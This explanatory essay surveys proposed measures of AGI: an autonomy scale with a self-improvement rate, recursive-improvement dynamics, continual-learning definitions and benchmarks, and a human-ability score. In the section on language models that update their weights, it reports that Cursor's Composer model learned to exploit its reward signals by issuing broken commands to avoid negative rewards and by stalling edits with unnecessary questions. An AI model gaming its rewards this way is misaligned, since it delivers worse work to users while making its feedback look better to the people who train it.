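Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, defines AGI partly by how fast a system improves itself, whereas definitions based on fixed points look at where improvement ends. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. The Autonomous AI (AAI) Scale ranks AI systems from level 0, a script that repeats a fixed procedure, to level 4, "Full AGI", with superintelligence above that as level 5. A system's level depends on its scores in ten areas, its rate of self-improvement, and two tests of whether it can keep itself working and extend itself without human help. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, who score machines against human mental abilities, Chojecki wants to measure what a system reliably gets done.

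### Ten scores and one index

The ten areas, or axes, are:

- autonomy, the number of actions a system takes in a row without human help
- generality, the share of task families in which it meets a quality standard
- planning, the length of the chains of dependent steps it can carry out
- memory over days or weeks
- use of tools, including tools whose interfaces change
- self-revision, the improvements it makes to itself
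- coordination, how much better several agents do than one on the same budget
- embodiment, the safe and reliable control of a robot (optional for software)
- accuracy of the probabilities it states
- economic throughput, the number of acceptable tasks it completes per dollar.

A system scores 0 on an axis if it does no better than a baseline, such as a well-tuned language model working alone, and 1 if it matches a reference, such as a team of experts. The index C is the weighted geometric mean of the scores:

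C = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × ... × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

Each x is a score, each w is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights. Self-revision has a weight of 1.5, embodiment 0.5 and everything else 1.

Suppose there were only two axes, planning and memory, with equal weights. An agent that scores 0.5 on both has an index of 0.5. One that scores 0.99 on planning and 0.01 on memory has the same ordinary average, but its index is √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.10. Raising its planning score to 1 would barely change the index, while raising its memory score to 0.04 would double it. With ten equally weighted axes, one weak score matters less. Nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 give an index of 0.57.

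A score of exactly 0 still reduces the whole index to 0. A model that did every job as well as an expert but never revised itself would therefore have an index of 0. Every system at levels 0 and 1 also has an index of 0, because Chojecki's definitions of those levels require a self-revision score of 0. A form-filling script and a capable assistant that doesn't modify itself thus get the same index.

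### Crediting a revision

To score self-revision, Chojecki compares a system before and after it changes itself, and subtracts whatever a frozen copy gained over the same period:

credit = autonomy × [(revised system's gain) − (frozen copy's gain)]

In his example, an agent builds a new index for its documents, and its retrieval accuracy on a set of held-back questions rises from 0.78 to 0.84. The frozen copy also improves, from 0.78 to 0.80, perhaps because a search service that both use got better. That leaves a gain of 0.04 from the revision.

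The autonomy factor averages three numbers: whether the agent proposed the change (1 or 0), the share of the edits it made itself, and the share of the acceptance checks that ran without human judgement. If the agent proposed the new index and made every edit, but people did 30 percent of the checks, the factor is (1 + 1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.9. The credit is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. Chojecki adds up the credits for a period and divides by a target. With a target of 0.10, this revision alone earns the agent 36 percent of the full score.

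Subtracting the frozen copy's gain is a good way to avoid crediting an agent for other people's improvements. But the formula counts a harmful revision as zero rather than as a loss, so an agent that installed the new index, removed it and installed it again could get credit for it twice.

### The rate and the closure tests

The *self-improvement coefficient*, κ, is the capability a system gains per unit of resources it commits:

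κ = change in C / resources spent

Resources include computing time, payments for outside services and the time of human operators, all converted to one unit. If an agent uses 20 units to raise its index from 0.40 to 0.44, κ is 0.002; if it uses only 5, κ is 0.008. Chojecki divides by resources rather than time because a system could otherwise improve its rate just by using resources faster. The formula for κ doesn't compare the agent with a frozen copy, so it depends on a rule that excludes human repairs and human-labelled data.

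The two *closure* tests check that the gains last and that the system can add to them. To pass *maintenance closure*, a system must keep a set share of its index for a set period, without repairs, while evaluators change the websites and software it uses. At level 2, a system with an index of 0.50 must stay at or above 0.40 for seven days. To pass *expansion closure*, it must find and install a new kind of tool and do significantly better on tasks that need it. The gain must then disappear when evaluators disable the tool.

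Maintenance closure is relevant to the complaint that definitions of AGI miss continuous adaptation, but it doesn't require learning. A system could pass by recovering from each change or by not depending on whatever changed.

These are some of the main requirements for the upper levels:

| | Level 2, "Self-Improving AI" | Level 3, "Baby AGI" | Level 4, "Full AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
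| Planning | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Self-revision | Above 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Coordination | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| κ | Above 0 for 7 days in one domain | At least κ* in several domains | At least κ* across domains, sustained |
| Closure | Maintenance | Expansion | Both, sustained |

Level 4 also requires a system to match human professionals in every family of tasks, at a cost competitive with expert teams. "Full AGI" therefore combines a human-level threshold with a minimum rate of improvement, κ*. Chojecki leaves evaluators to choose a value for κ* and publish it before each audit.

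The two parts conflict near the top of the scale. A system that barely meets the level-4 thresholds, leaving out embodiment, has an index of about 0.79. The index can't exceed 1, so if κ* is 0.01, the system can sustain the required rate for at most 21 more units of resources. After that it would stop counting as an AGI because its index could not rise any further. Chojecki recognises that gains shrink near the ceiling, and offers a stretched scale on which going from 0.90 to 0.99 counts as much as going from 0 to 0.90, but his default thresholds use the ordinary index.

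Chojecki has not applied the scale to any real system. He describes a benchmark for it, which would include building and maintaining a small software product for thirty days while its dependencies change, but he doesn't provide the tasks. The paper's experiments use simulated scores for four imaginary types of system. Two of the four have a self-revision score of 0, so their index should be 0 under the formula, but Chojecki lists 0.13 and 0.40.

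### From "baby AGI" to superintelligence

Chojecki's main theorem says that a level-3 system reaches level 4, and then level 5, after spending a finite amount of resources. At level 5, a system outperforms teams of human experts in essentially every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin. The theorem has several conditions:

- The system's rate of improvement keeps rising. If *k* is κ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then *k* grows by at least a(1 − k)^β per unit of resources, where a is positive and β is between 0 and 1.
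- The system's spending per hour never falls below some positive minimum.
- Every axis that is still below the next threshold rises by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources.
- The system keeps passing both closure tests, and keeps finding new tools and useful revisions.
- In each family of tasks, its margin over human experts grows by at least a fixed amount per unit until it is large enough.

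The conclusion follows almost directly from these conditions. If the planning score is 0.7 and rises by at least 0.01 per unit, it reaches the required 0.9 within 20 units. The theorem assumes that a real system's scores would keep rising at some minimum rate all the way to superhuman performance, but whether they would is the hard question.

The first condition also can't hold for all later spending, as Chojecki requires. If the rate starts above zero and never falls, the index would eventually pass 1, its maximum. The condition would have to apply only until the system reaches level 5.

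The theorem needs a minimum rate because a positive rate alone doesn't guarantee that a system will reach a given level. Suppose a system starts at 0.60 and gains 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, using one unit of resources each time. Its κ is always positive, but the gains add up to only 0.20, so it never passes 0.80. Chojecki therefore requires a minimum rate on the stretched scale, which he calls an *escape velocity*. Going from 0.60 to 0.95 covers about 2.08 on that scale, so a system that always gains at least 0.1 per unit of resources needs at most 21 units.

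### When a self-improvement loop works

In *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, Chojecki (2025) examines when a system will tend to improve at all. He divides each round of self-improvement into three steps. A *generator* produces attempts at tasks, a *verifier* scores them, and an *updater* changes the system so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Together they form an improvement operator. In AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that trained entirely on games against itself, the generator played the games, the verifier applied the rules of Go to determine the winner, and the updater adjusted the network.

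The verifier provides the feedback the system trains on, while the evaluator, here an outside set of tests, measures whether the system has improved. Their results can differ. The verifier's scores must also vary between attempts, because if every attempt gets the same score, the expected change in capability is zero.

With small steps, Chojecki shows that the system improves on average if

ρ > (ηL/2) × (ρ² + g + v)

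Here ρ measures how well the updates follow the direction that would raise the test score, η is the step size, and L limits how sharply capability can curve as the system changes. The terms g and v are the noise from generation and verification, relative to the strength of the true signal.

Let ρ be 1 and ηL be 0.1. If g and v are both 9, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 19 = 0.95, so the system improves on average. If v rises to 12, the right-hand side is 1.1, and improvement on average is still possible but no longer guaranteed. Halving the step size lowers the right-hand side to 0.55. Averaging the scores of ten independent verifiers also helps, because it cuts v to a tenth. Real verifiers often make the same mistakes, so the benefit would usually be smaller.

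Chojecki uses this inequality to explain why a model that relies only on its own checks tends to stall. The same model generates and verifies the work, so verification is as noisy as generation. But if ρ is positive, a small enough step size satisfies the inequality, so noise alone should slow improvement rather than stop it. A more serious problem is that a model may approve the mistakes it is prone to make. This is a form of bias, which the inequality assumes is negligible. Chojecki does expect ρ to fall over time as training exploits flaws in the verifier, and he recommends refreshing the verifier with new human data or better checks.

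Chojecki adds that an AGI candidate has to improve on every kind of test, "not just on Math fibers" (tests of mathematics). *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) builds this requirement into the scale. Level 4 now means sustained, autonomous self-improvement across diverse sets of tests, and a system's worst result in each family of tasks must also meet a threshold. Breadth therefore matters more than it did in the first version.

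However, the new paper defines κ as capability gained per unit of time. A system that gains 0.002 per unit of resources has a κ of 0.02 a day if it uses 10 units a day, and 0.04 if it uses 20. Its owner can double κ by doubling the resources it uses each day, which the first definition was designed to prevent.

### Does one improvement lead to another?

A positive κ also doesn't show that each improvement helps to produce the next, which is what Yampolskiy required for strong self-improvement. Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* measures this with a *reproduction number*, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

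R = χa/σ

Here, *a* is how much a small advance in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research, χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing and integration, and σ is how much harder the advance makes further progress. Suppose an advance could make research 3 percent more productive, half of that benefit reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 2 percent harder. Then R is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the effect of the advance fades. If better testing lets 80 percent of the benefit through, R is 2.4/2 = 1.2, and the effect grows.

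In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing R, so rapid progress is not evidence that R is above 1. A system that has just crossed the threshold may look ordinary. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast the effect can grow. With R at 1.2, the effect grows by less than 20 percent per cycle, however many researchers there are.

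R describes a research system that includes people, computers and possibly several companies. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each also gets 0.5 from the other's advances. Neither would be self-amplifying alone, but together they would have a reproduction number of 1.2. It would be odd to call either laboratory's AI an AGI on that basis.

Burtsev doesn't propose R as a definition of AGI. In his simulations, he sets the threshold for AGI by hand at 0.5 on a capability scale that ends at 1, and the threshold for superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, the simulated system takes 24 years to reach AGI and 96 to reach superintelligence. With weak feedback that keeps R below 1 throughout, it takes about 21 and 74 years. With very strong feedback, it takes 4.5 and 4.95 years. He chose these feedback strengths to illustrate the model, not to forecast.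 The simulations show that a system could reach AGI without R ever passing 1, and that R can pass 1 long before AGI.

The philosopher Toby Ord focuses on how long each cycle takes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers and therefore work twice as fast on the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The speed then becomes infinite after four years.

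Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the self-improvement cycles shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit in that time. If every cycle takes at least a month, at most 12 fit in a year, so growth stays finite however much each one adds. That is not very reassuring, since a system that doubled its capability every month would still improve 4,096-fold in a year.

Measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the growth curve. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent, which look explosive but need not lead to infinity. Level 2 requires seven days of positive κ, which is much weaker evidence of an explosion than those rising rates.

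The choice of measure also matters, because a measure can become infinite when a system has only become perfectly reliable at the tasks being tested. A system that gets 99 percent of tasks right makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9 percent right makes one about once in 1,000. At 100 percent, the average gap between mistakes is infinite. Ord has a similar concern about the evaluation group METR's "time horizon", which measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Even a system with an infinite time horizon might be unable to keep learning, or might need far more data than a person does.

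### Measurements from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a κ for a leading AI system, but Anthropic has given related figures for its model Claude, including the one reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The 80 percent is a share of the work, not a rate of improvement. If all the new code must be run on the same scarce computers, the next model may arrive no sooner. In Burtsev's terms, *a* could be high while χ is low.

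Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement by comparing its choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions, according to The Next Web. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. This test is more informative than counting lines of code, because choosing the next step is a large part of research. But it covers only the difficult points, and a better choice at one of them may not lead to a better model.

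The Next Web reported that METR's time horizon had been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. This is a rate, but it is measured per unit of time and doesn't separate AI's own contribution from that of people and extra computers. In Burtsev's basic model, extra computing power can speed up this kind of progress without changing R.

A company could find out how much AI contributes by comparing its progress with that of a similar team using an older, frozen model, much as Chojecki does for a single revision. Ord also suggests requiring companies to report how long their development cycles take.

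### Does a high rate show generality?

Chojecki keeps the tests fixed during a measurement so that scores from different months are comparable, and hides some tasks so that a system can't tune itself to them. Even with these precautions, κ, like the endpoint of an improvement operator, is only as general as the tests it is based on.

A broader set of tests would fix that, but κ would still measure how fast a system improves rather than how general it is. Suppose one system scores 0.95 in each of 20 very different task families and has stopped improving, while another scores 0.20 in each and gains 0.05 a month. The second has the higher rate, but the first can do far more kinds of work. Chojecki's scale accounts for this with its generality axis and its comparison with human professionals, both of which measure what a system can do now.

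Progress in AI research alone is even weaker evidence of generality. Much of that research has quick, fairly objective checks, such as whether a program runs or a model's error rate falls, so the verifier's noise is low. A teacher deciding how to help a struggling pupil may wait months for feedback, and may never know whether another approach would have worked better. An AI system could become excellent at AI research and remain poor at work like this. It might design a successor that is good at both, but then the successor would be the general system.

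## Continual learning: agents that never stop changing

Some definitions identify AGI by the endpoint of a system's learning, either a fixed point of recursive improvement or a passed test. Critics object that such a system has stopped learning while the world keeps changing, so a system that is still learning will eventually do better.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticizes as a dogma the same assumption in standard reinforcement learning, that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. In the usual model of a task, a *Markov decision process*, the agent can see everything about its present situation that affects what happens next. Every such task has at least one best policy that depends only on the present situation, so an agent that finds one has nothing left to learn. That suits backgammon, whose rules stay the same. Abel and his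 coauthors want researchers to study learning as adaptation too, although they leave open how to evaluate an agent when there is no solution to compare it with. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, go further and consider four standard practices antithetical to continual learning: Markov decision processes, the focus on optimal policies, judging agents by their expected total reward, and benchmarks split into separate episodes.

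### A fixed rule with changing behaviour

A small game shows both why the objection is strong and how best to answer it. It has two levers, and at any time exactly one pays a coin. Before each pull, the paying lever switches with probability 0.1.

One agent, the *left-puller*, has settled on the left lever. In the long run that lever pays half the time, so the left-puller earns 0.5 coins a pull. Another agent, the *follower*, pulls whichever lever would have paid on the previous pull. It can always tell which one, because if its own lever paid nothing, the other would have paid. The follower loses only when the levers have just switched, so it earns 0.9 coins a pull. No agent can do better, since the switches are unpredictable. Over 1,000 pulls, the left-puller earns about 400 fewer coins than the follower.

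The reply is that the follower's rule never changes. "Pull the lever that last proved to be the paying one" applies to the millionth pull as well as the second, yet the follower changes levers about once every ten pulls for as long as the game lasts. A fixed learning rule can therefore produce endlessly changing behaviour. AIXI is a fixed learning algorithm in the same sense.

This answers much of the objection. If an improvement operator compared the two agents by their average earnings, it would return the follower and then leave it unchanged, so the follower would be a fixed point even though it keeps adapting. A test can also favour the follower if it runs long enough for the levers to switch. The objection succeeds only against definitions whose endpoint is a fixed way of behaving, such as always pulling left.

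### What "never stops learning" means

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) formally distinguish agents that eventually stop learning from those that never do. They too treat an agent as a function of its whole history. Experience never alters this function, so they need something else to measure change against. They use a *basis*, a set of agents that are usually simpler than the one under study, and treat learning as a search through this set.

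- A *learning rule* σ picks a member of the basis after each history.
- A basis *generates* an agent λ if some learning rule reproduces its behaviour, so that λ(h) = σ(h)(h) for every history h that can occur. The right-hand side means "do what the chosen member would do after h".
- An agent *reaches* the basis if, after at least one possible history, it behaves like a single member of the basis for ever, whatever happens next.
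- A *continual learning agent* is one that the basis generates and that never reaches the basis.

A learning problem consists of an environment, a measure of performance, a set of available agents and a basis that generates them. The problem is *continual* if none of the best available agents ever reaches the basis.

In the lever game, a natural basis contains the left-puller and a matching right-puller. This basis generates the follower, which acts like one or the other at every pull. The follower never reaches the basis, because the paying lever could always switch again. An agent that experiments for 100 pulls and then keeps to one lever does reach the basis, but from then on it earns 0.4 fewer coins per pull than the follower. The best agents all keep switching, so the problem is continual.

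Abel and colleagues tested the idea on a larger problem with ten grid mazes. At each step, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the maze would switch to another with different walls and reward locations. The two agents could see their position but not which maze they were in. Both used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. One agent always corrected its estimates by the same fraction of the error, while the other reduced that fraction to zero over time, so it gradually stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning earned more on average, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

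An agent that never settles may still learn nothing. One that alternates between pulling left and right regardless of the results never reaches the basis either, so it counts as a continual learning agent even though it earns only 0.5. The definition of a continual problem avoids this difficulty because it refers only to the best agents.

### The result depends on the basis

A different basis could consist of the follower and a *contrarian*, which always pulls the lever that did not pay last time. The follower belongs to this basis, so it has reached the basis before the first pull and no longer counts as a continual learner. In terms of the new basis, the left-puller acts like the follower whenever left paid last and like the contrarian whenever right did. Because the paying lever keeps switching, the left-puller never stops alternating between the two, so it now counts as a continual learner.

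| Agent | Coins per pull | With left-puller and right-puller as the basis | With follower and contrarian as the basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-puller | 0.5 | Settled | Never settles |
| Follower | 0.9 | Never settles | Settled |
| Alternator | 0.5 | Never settles | Never settles |

The levers, the earnings and the agents are the same in both columns. More generally, Abel and colleagues prove that choosing another basis can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one, unless every available agent is either in the basis or among the best.

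They deny that this makes the definition empty. They conjecture that any definition involving "learning" and "convergence" will depend on an arbitrary reference point, and they argue that in practice engineering limits the choice. If a designer builds a neural network, the natural basis contains one agent for each possible setting of its *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts), and the learning rule is the training algorithm. This defence is reasonable for a system that learns in only one place, but weaker for one that can learn in several, as many language-model agents can.

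The definition also does not require breadth. The follower never stops adapting, but it can only pull levers, so anyone who wants to define AGI by continual learning still has to specify a varied set of environments.

### A small agent in a big world

In the lever game, the agent has to keep learning because its environment changes. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* offers another reason. According to a summary of a talk by Javed from Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta, for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent couldn't represent the best policy even with infinite data.

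Imagine a courier who spends 30 days in each of a city's 100 districts and owns a notebook with room for the streets of one district. The city never changes. A notebook filled once and never rewritten helps on one day in 100, but one rewritten with the local streets on the first day in each district helps on 29 days in 30. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. Javed concludes that algorithms that learn continually and need little computation are a promising approach.

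Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that no notebook would ever be big enough for the courier, because an agent is part of the world. They model an agent as a program running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells whose simple rules can imitate any computer. An agent occupies a finite part of the grid, so there are always patterns of behaviour that it cannot produce.

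That doesn't yet show that the agent must keep learning. A courier whose customers all live in one district has no use for the other 99. Lewandowski and colleagues reach the stronger conclusion by giving the agent a particular goal, which they call *interactivity*:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is Kolmogorov complexity, and the second term takes the past behaviour as given. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero because its future is simple. One that chooses its actions by tossing coins also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help describe its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but follows from experience.

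Since K is incomputable, they use prediction errors instead. They compare a predictor that keeps learning with a frozen copy of it, and the agent's score is the amount by which learning reduces the errors. They then prove that an agent pursuing this goal is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The second result follows almost directly from the measure, since a predictor that has stopped learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy, which gives a score of zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as delivering parcels, has to keep learning. For such goals, the big world hypothesis remains a plausible claim about many jobs.

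Their experiment is more informative about current technology. They trained networks to choose actions with high interactivity in a setting where the agent observed only its own actions. A deep network with a common type of nonlinear unit soon failed, and its actions lost all predictable structure. A deep network without nonlinear units kept working, and performed considerably better with more layers. The learning rule was still running in the network that failed, so running a learning rule continually doesn't ensure that a system can still learn.

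### When the rule itself has to change

The follower does well only while switches are rare. If the probability of a switch rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the follower earns 0.1 coins a pull and the contrarian earns 0.9. An agent with a more elaborate rule can handle both conditions by counting how often the paying lever switched over the last 100 pulls. It acts like the follower if the count is below 50 and like the contrarian otherwise. After the change, it takes about 50 pulls to start acting like the contrarian, and during those pulls it earns about 40 coins less than the contrarian would. It then earns 0.9 coins a pull again.

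The elaborate rule is just as fixed as the simple one. Any change of rule that depends only on what the agent has seen and done is part of some larger rule that never changes. So an agent's rule never has to change in Abel and colleagues' framework, but a real system may need changes that its original rule doesn't provide for. Perhaps nobody foresaw that the levers might start switching more often, the agent's memory is too small for a rule that covers every case, or someone adds a third lever. Abel and colleagues fix the possible actions and observations in advance, so a rule defined for two levers has no instructions for using a third, and an engineer who adds them has made a different agent.

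Ren and colleagues distinguish self-improving systems from learning systems by looking at their code as well as their behaviour. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s improved with feedback, but they class it as a learning system because its learning algorithm stayed fixed. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s, could edit its own problem-solving strategies, but its success depended heavily on the user, who judged the results and removed unproductive changes. Letting a system rewrite its learning rule therefore raises again the question of who supplies the evaluator.

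Under a fixed-point definition, the follower is an acceptable endpoint only while its rule remains the best one. If switches become frequent, an operator that compares recent earnings will replace the follower with the contrarian. Defining the endpoint as the rule that does best across both conditions would favour the elaborate rule, but someone would then have to list every kind of change the system is supposed to survive and assign each a probability. No such list is complete in an environment that is open in Wang's sense, where nothing restricts the content of new tasks. The operator might keep finding better rules indefinitely, and then nothing would ever count as an AGI under a definition that requires the operator to stop.

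### Language models that update their weights

Most companies train a system, release it and keep its weights fixed until it performs badly enough to need retraining. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that this is a mistake for any agent that can't behave optimally but still receives rewards after release, because the best such agents never stop adapting.

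Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has described an exception, a model called Composer that learns from its users. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from their interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. According to Daily Dose of DS, an online course on machine learning, the rewards depend on signs such as whether a user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. Cursor then tests the new version for lost abilities and can release it as little as five hours after the last one.

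The gains were small. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers that cites Cursor's account, users kept 2.28 percent more of the model's edits, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. The model also learned to exploit the rewards. It sometimes issued broken commands to avoid a negative reward, or put off an edit by asking unnecessary questions. If the basis is the set of possible weight settings, Composer doesn't settle as long as Cursor keeps training it. But the learner is then the model plus the company's training system and the engineers who correct the rewards. A single copy on a user's computer stays the same between releases.

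Repeated updates can also erase what a model already knows, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, trained language models on 100 question-and-answer tasks, one after another, without keeping the earlier examples. No single method they tried preserved the earlier answers well, but combinations did much better. The most effective pair combined a "data anchor", which uses data to preserve earlier knowledge during each update, with a method that trains small add-on matrices and merges them into the model. On all three datasets, the pair's improvement was larger than the sum of the two methods' separate improvements. Memorising 100 sets of answers is still much easier than keeping up with a job for years.

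*Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies a small model that learns from user feedback through nightly updates. It finds no long-running results to compare with, as researchers had tested the published methods it builds on over only a single round of improvement. A method that improves performance slightly on the first night could still degrade it by the fiftieth, particularly if the model judges its own work.

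Even an update that works can leave a model without valid certification, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this, rather than computing time, is the main obstacle to continual learning. Before and after a release, people test a particular file of weights, check it for dangerous behaviour and sometimes formally approve it. Their results apply only to that file. The paper therefore confines learning to changes that leave the released file the same, and it proves that its training method can't go outside these limits. The test results and approvals still refer to the right file, but if the updates change what the model does, a safety review of its earlier behaviour may no longer apply.

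### Frozen models with a memory

A language model can also adapt while its weights stay frozen. Given a record of past pulls in its input, it can play the lever game exactly as the follower does. Many agents also save notes between tasks. Such an agent has settled if the basis is weight settings, but if the basis is "this model plus a fixed set of notes", it moves to a new member whenever it revises its notes in a way that affects its behaviour, and it may never settle. Both the weights and the notes are real parts of the system, so there is no engineering reason to prefer either basis.

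It is more useful to measure how much an agent's experience helps it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this in six domains, including programming, disease forecasting and poker. In one domain, a system answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of these queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, the database's structure changes, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

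Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. They define its *gain* as

gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

If a system saves 20 percent of its queries without experience and 40 percent with it, and the maximum is 100 percent, its gain is 0.2/0.8, or 25 percent. Unlike a plain score, the gain gives a system no credit for being good from the start.

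The best of the 12 systems had an average gain of 25.4 percent. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and simply kept the whole history in the model's input. These are the average gains for the three models that Asawa and colleagues tested with more than one kind of memory:

| Model | Whole history | Notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
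| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | |

Mem0 retrieves the stored memories most relevant to each step, and ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each task. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that compress their history as it grows. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for most comparisons, but Mem0 tied with keeping the whole history on gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did slightly better with a notepad, though the margins of error overlap. An agent also can't keep its whole history forever, because a model's input has a maximum length.

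The systems often failed to adapt in the way the lever game rewards. They formed wrong beliefs early and kept them even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a notepad, carried over the most knowledge when conditions changed but was slower to learn the new conditions. GPT-5.4, given its whole history, learned within each set of conditions but carried over almost nothing. In the epidemiology tasks, even the best system showed almost no learning, apparently because spurious correlations misled it.

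All these models date from December 2025 to April 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are probably out of date. The benchmark also covered only tens of tasks in a row and didn't test any method that updates weights.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about frozen models, that agents get enough feedback from their ordinary work to learn from it. But freezing the weights doesn't prevent new lessons from interfering with old skills. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns a rule for repairing one type of bug and stores it in a shared memory. The rule can then end up in the agent's instructions for unrelated bugs. The paper therefore measures how each revision affects other types of task as well as the current one.

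*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents use an inner loop to update their memories and an outer loop to change the rules for storing and retrieving them, based on the agent's performance. For instance, if old notes keep causing mistakes after a database changes, the outer loop could make the agent discard notes sooner. This resembles the lever agent that counts switches to decide whether to act like the follower or the contrarian. The outer loop can correct a poor rule for managing memory only if the loop itself suits the changes that occur.

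## Human ability as the yardstick, and the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

An agent can keep learning forever and still be good at very little, so a definition based on continual learning also needs a standard of competence. Many people take that standard from human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems from 0 to 100 percent, and only a system that scores 100 percent counts as an AGI.

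### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

The score is based on the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory*, a classification of human mental abilities drawn from over a century of test results. Psychologists developed it using *factor analysis*, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads are usually good at paper-folding puzzles too, but not especially good at spelling, the first two tasks probably draw on a shared ability that spelling hardly needs. The theory has three layers, in which dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which name goes with which face, belong to a smaller number of broad ones, such as memory or reasoning, with general intelligence, *g*, at the top.

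Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests of these abilities for machines. They assign 10 percent of the total score to each of ten broad abilities, and divide each 10 percent among narrower abilities.

| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
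| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put four made-up words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
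| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that won't fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; pick the higher of two notes | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, which includes remembering a shopping list or applying a user's corrections in later conversations. These scores date from 2025. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a score for a newer model.

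Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time and a developer can't simply train a system on the exam. But this leaves room for judgement, and two graders could give the same system different scores. The threshold is also very high. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not merely someone with a degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short, so a system could outscore them and still not be an AGI.

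### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten abilities equally, so a system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets 90 percent. They point out that a system could get this total with a zero for long-term memory storage, a form of amnesia that would severely limit what it can do. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

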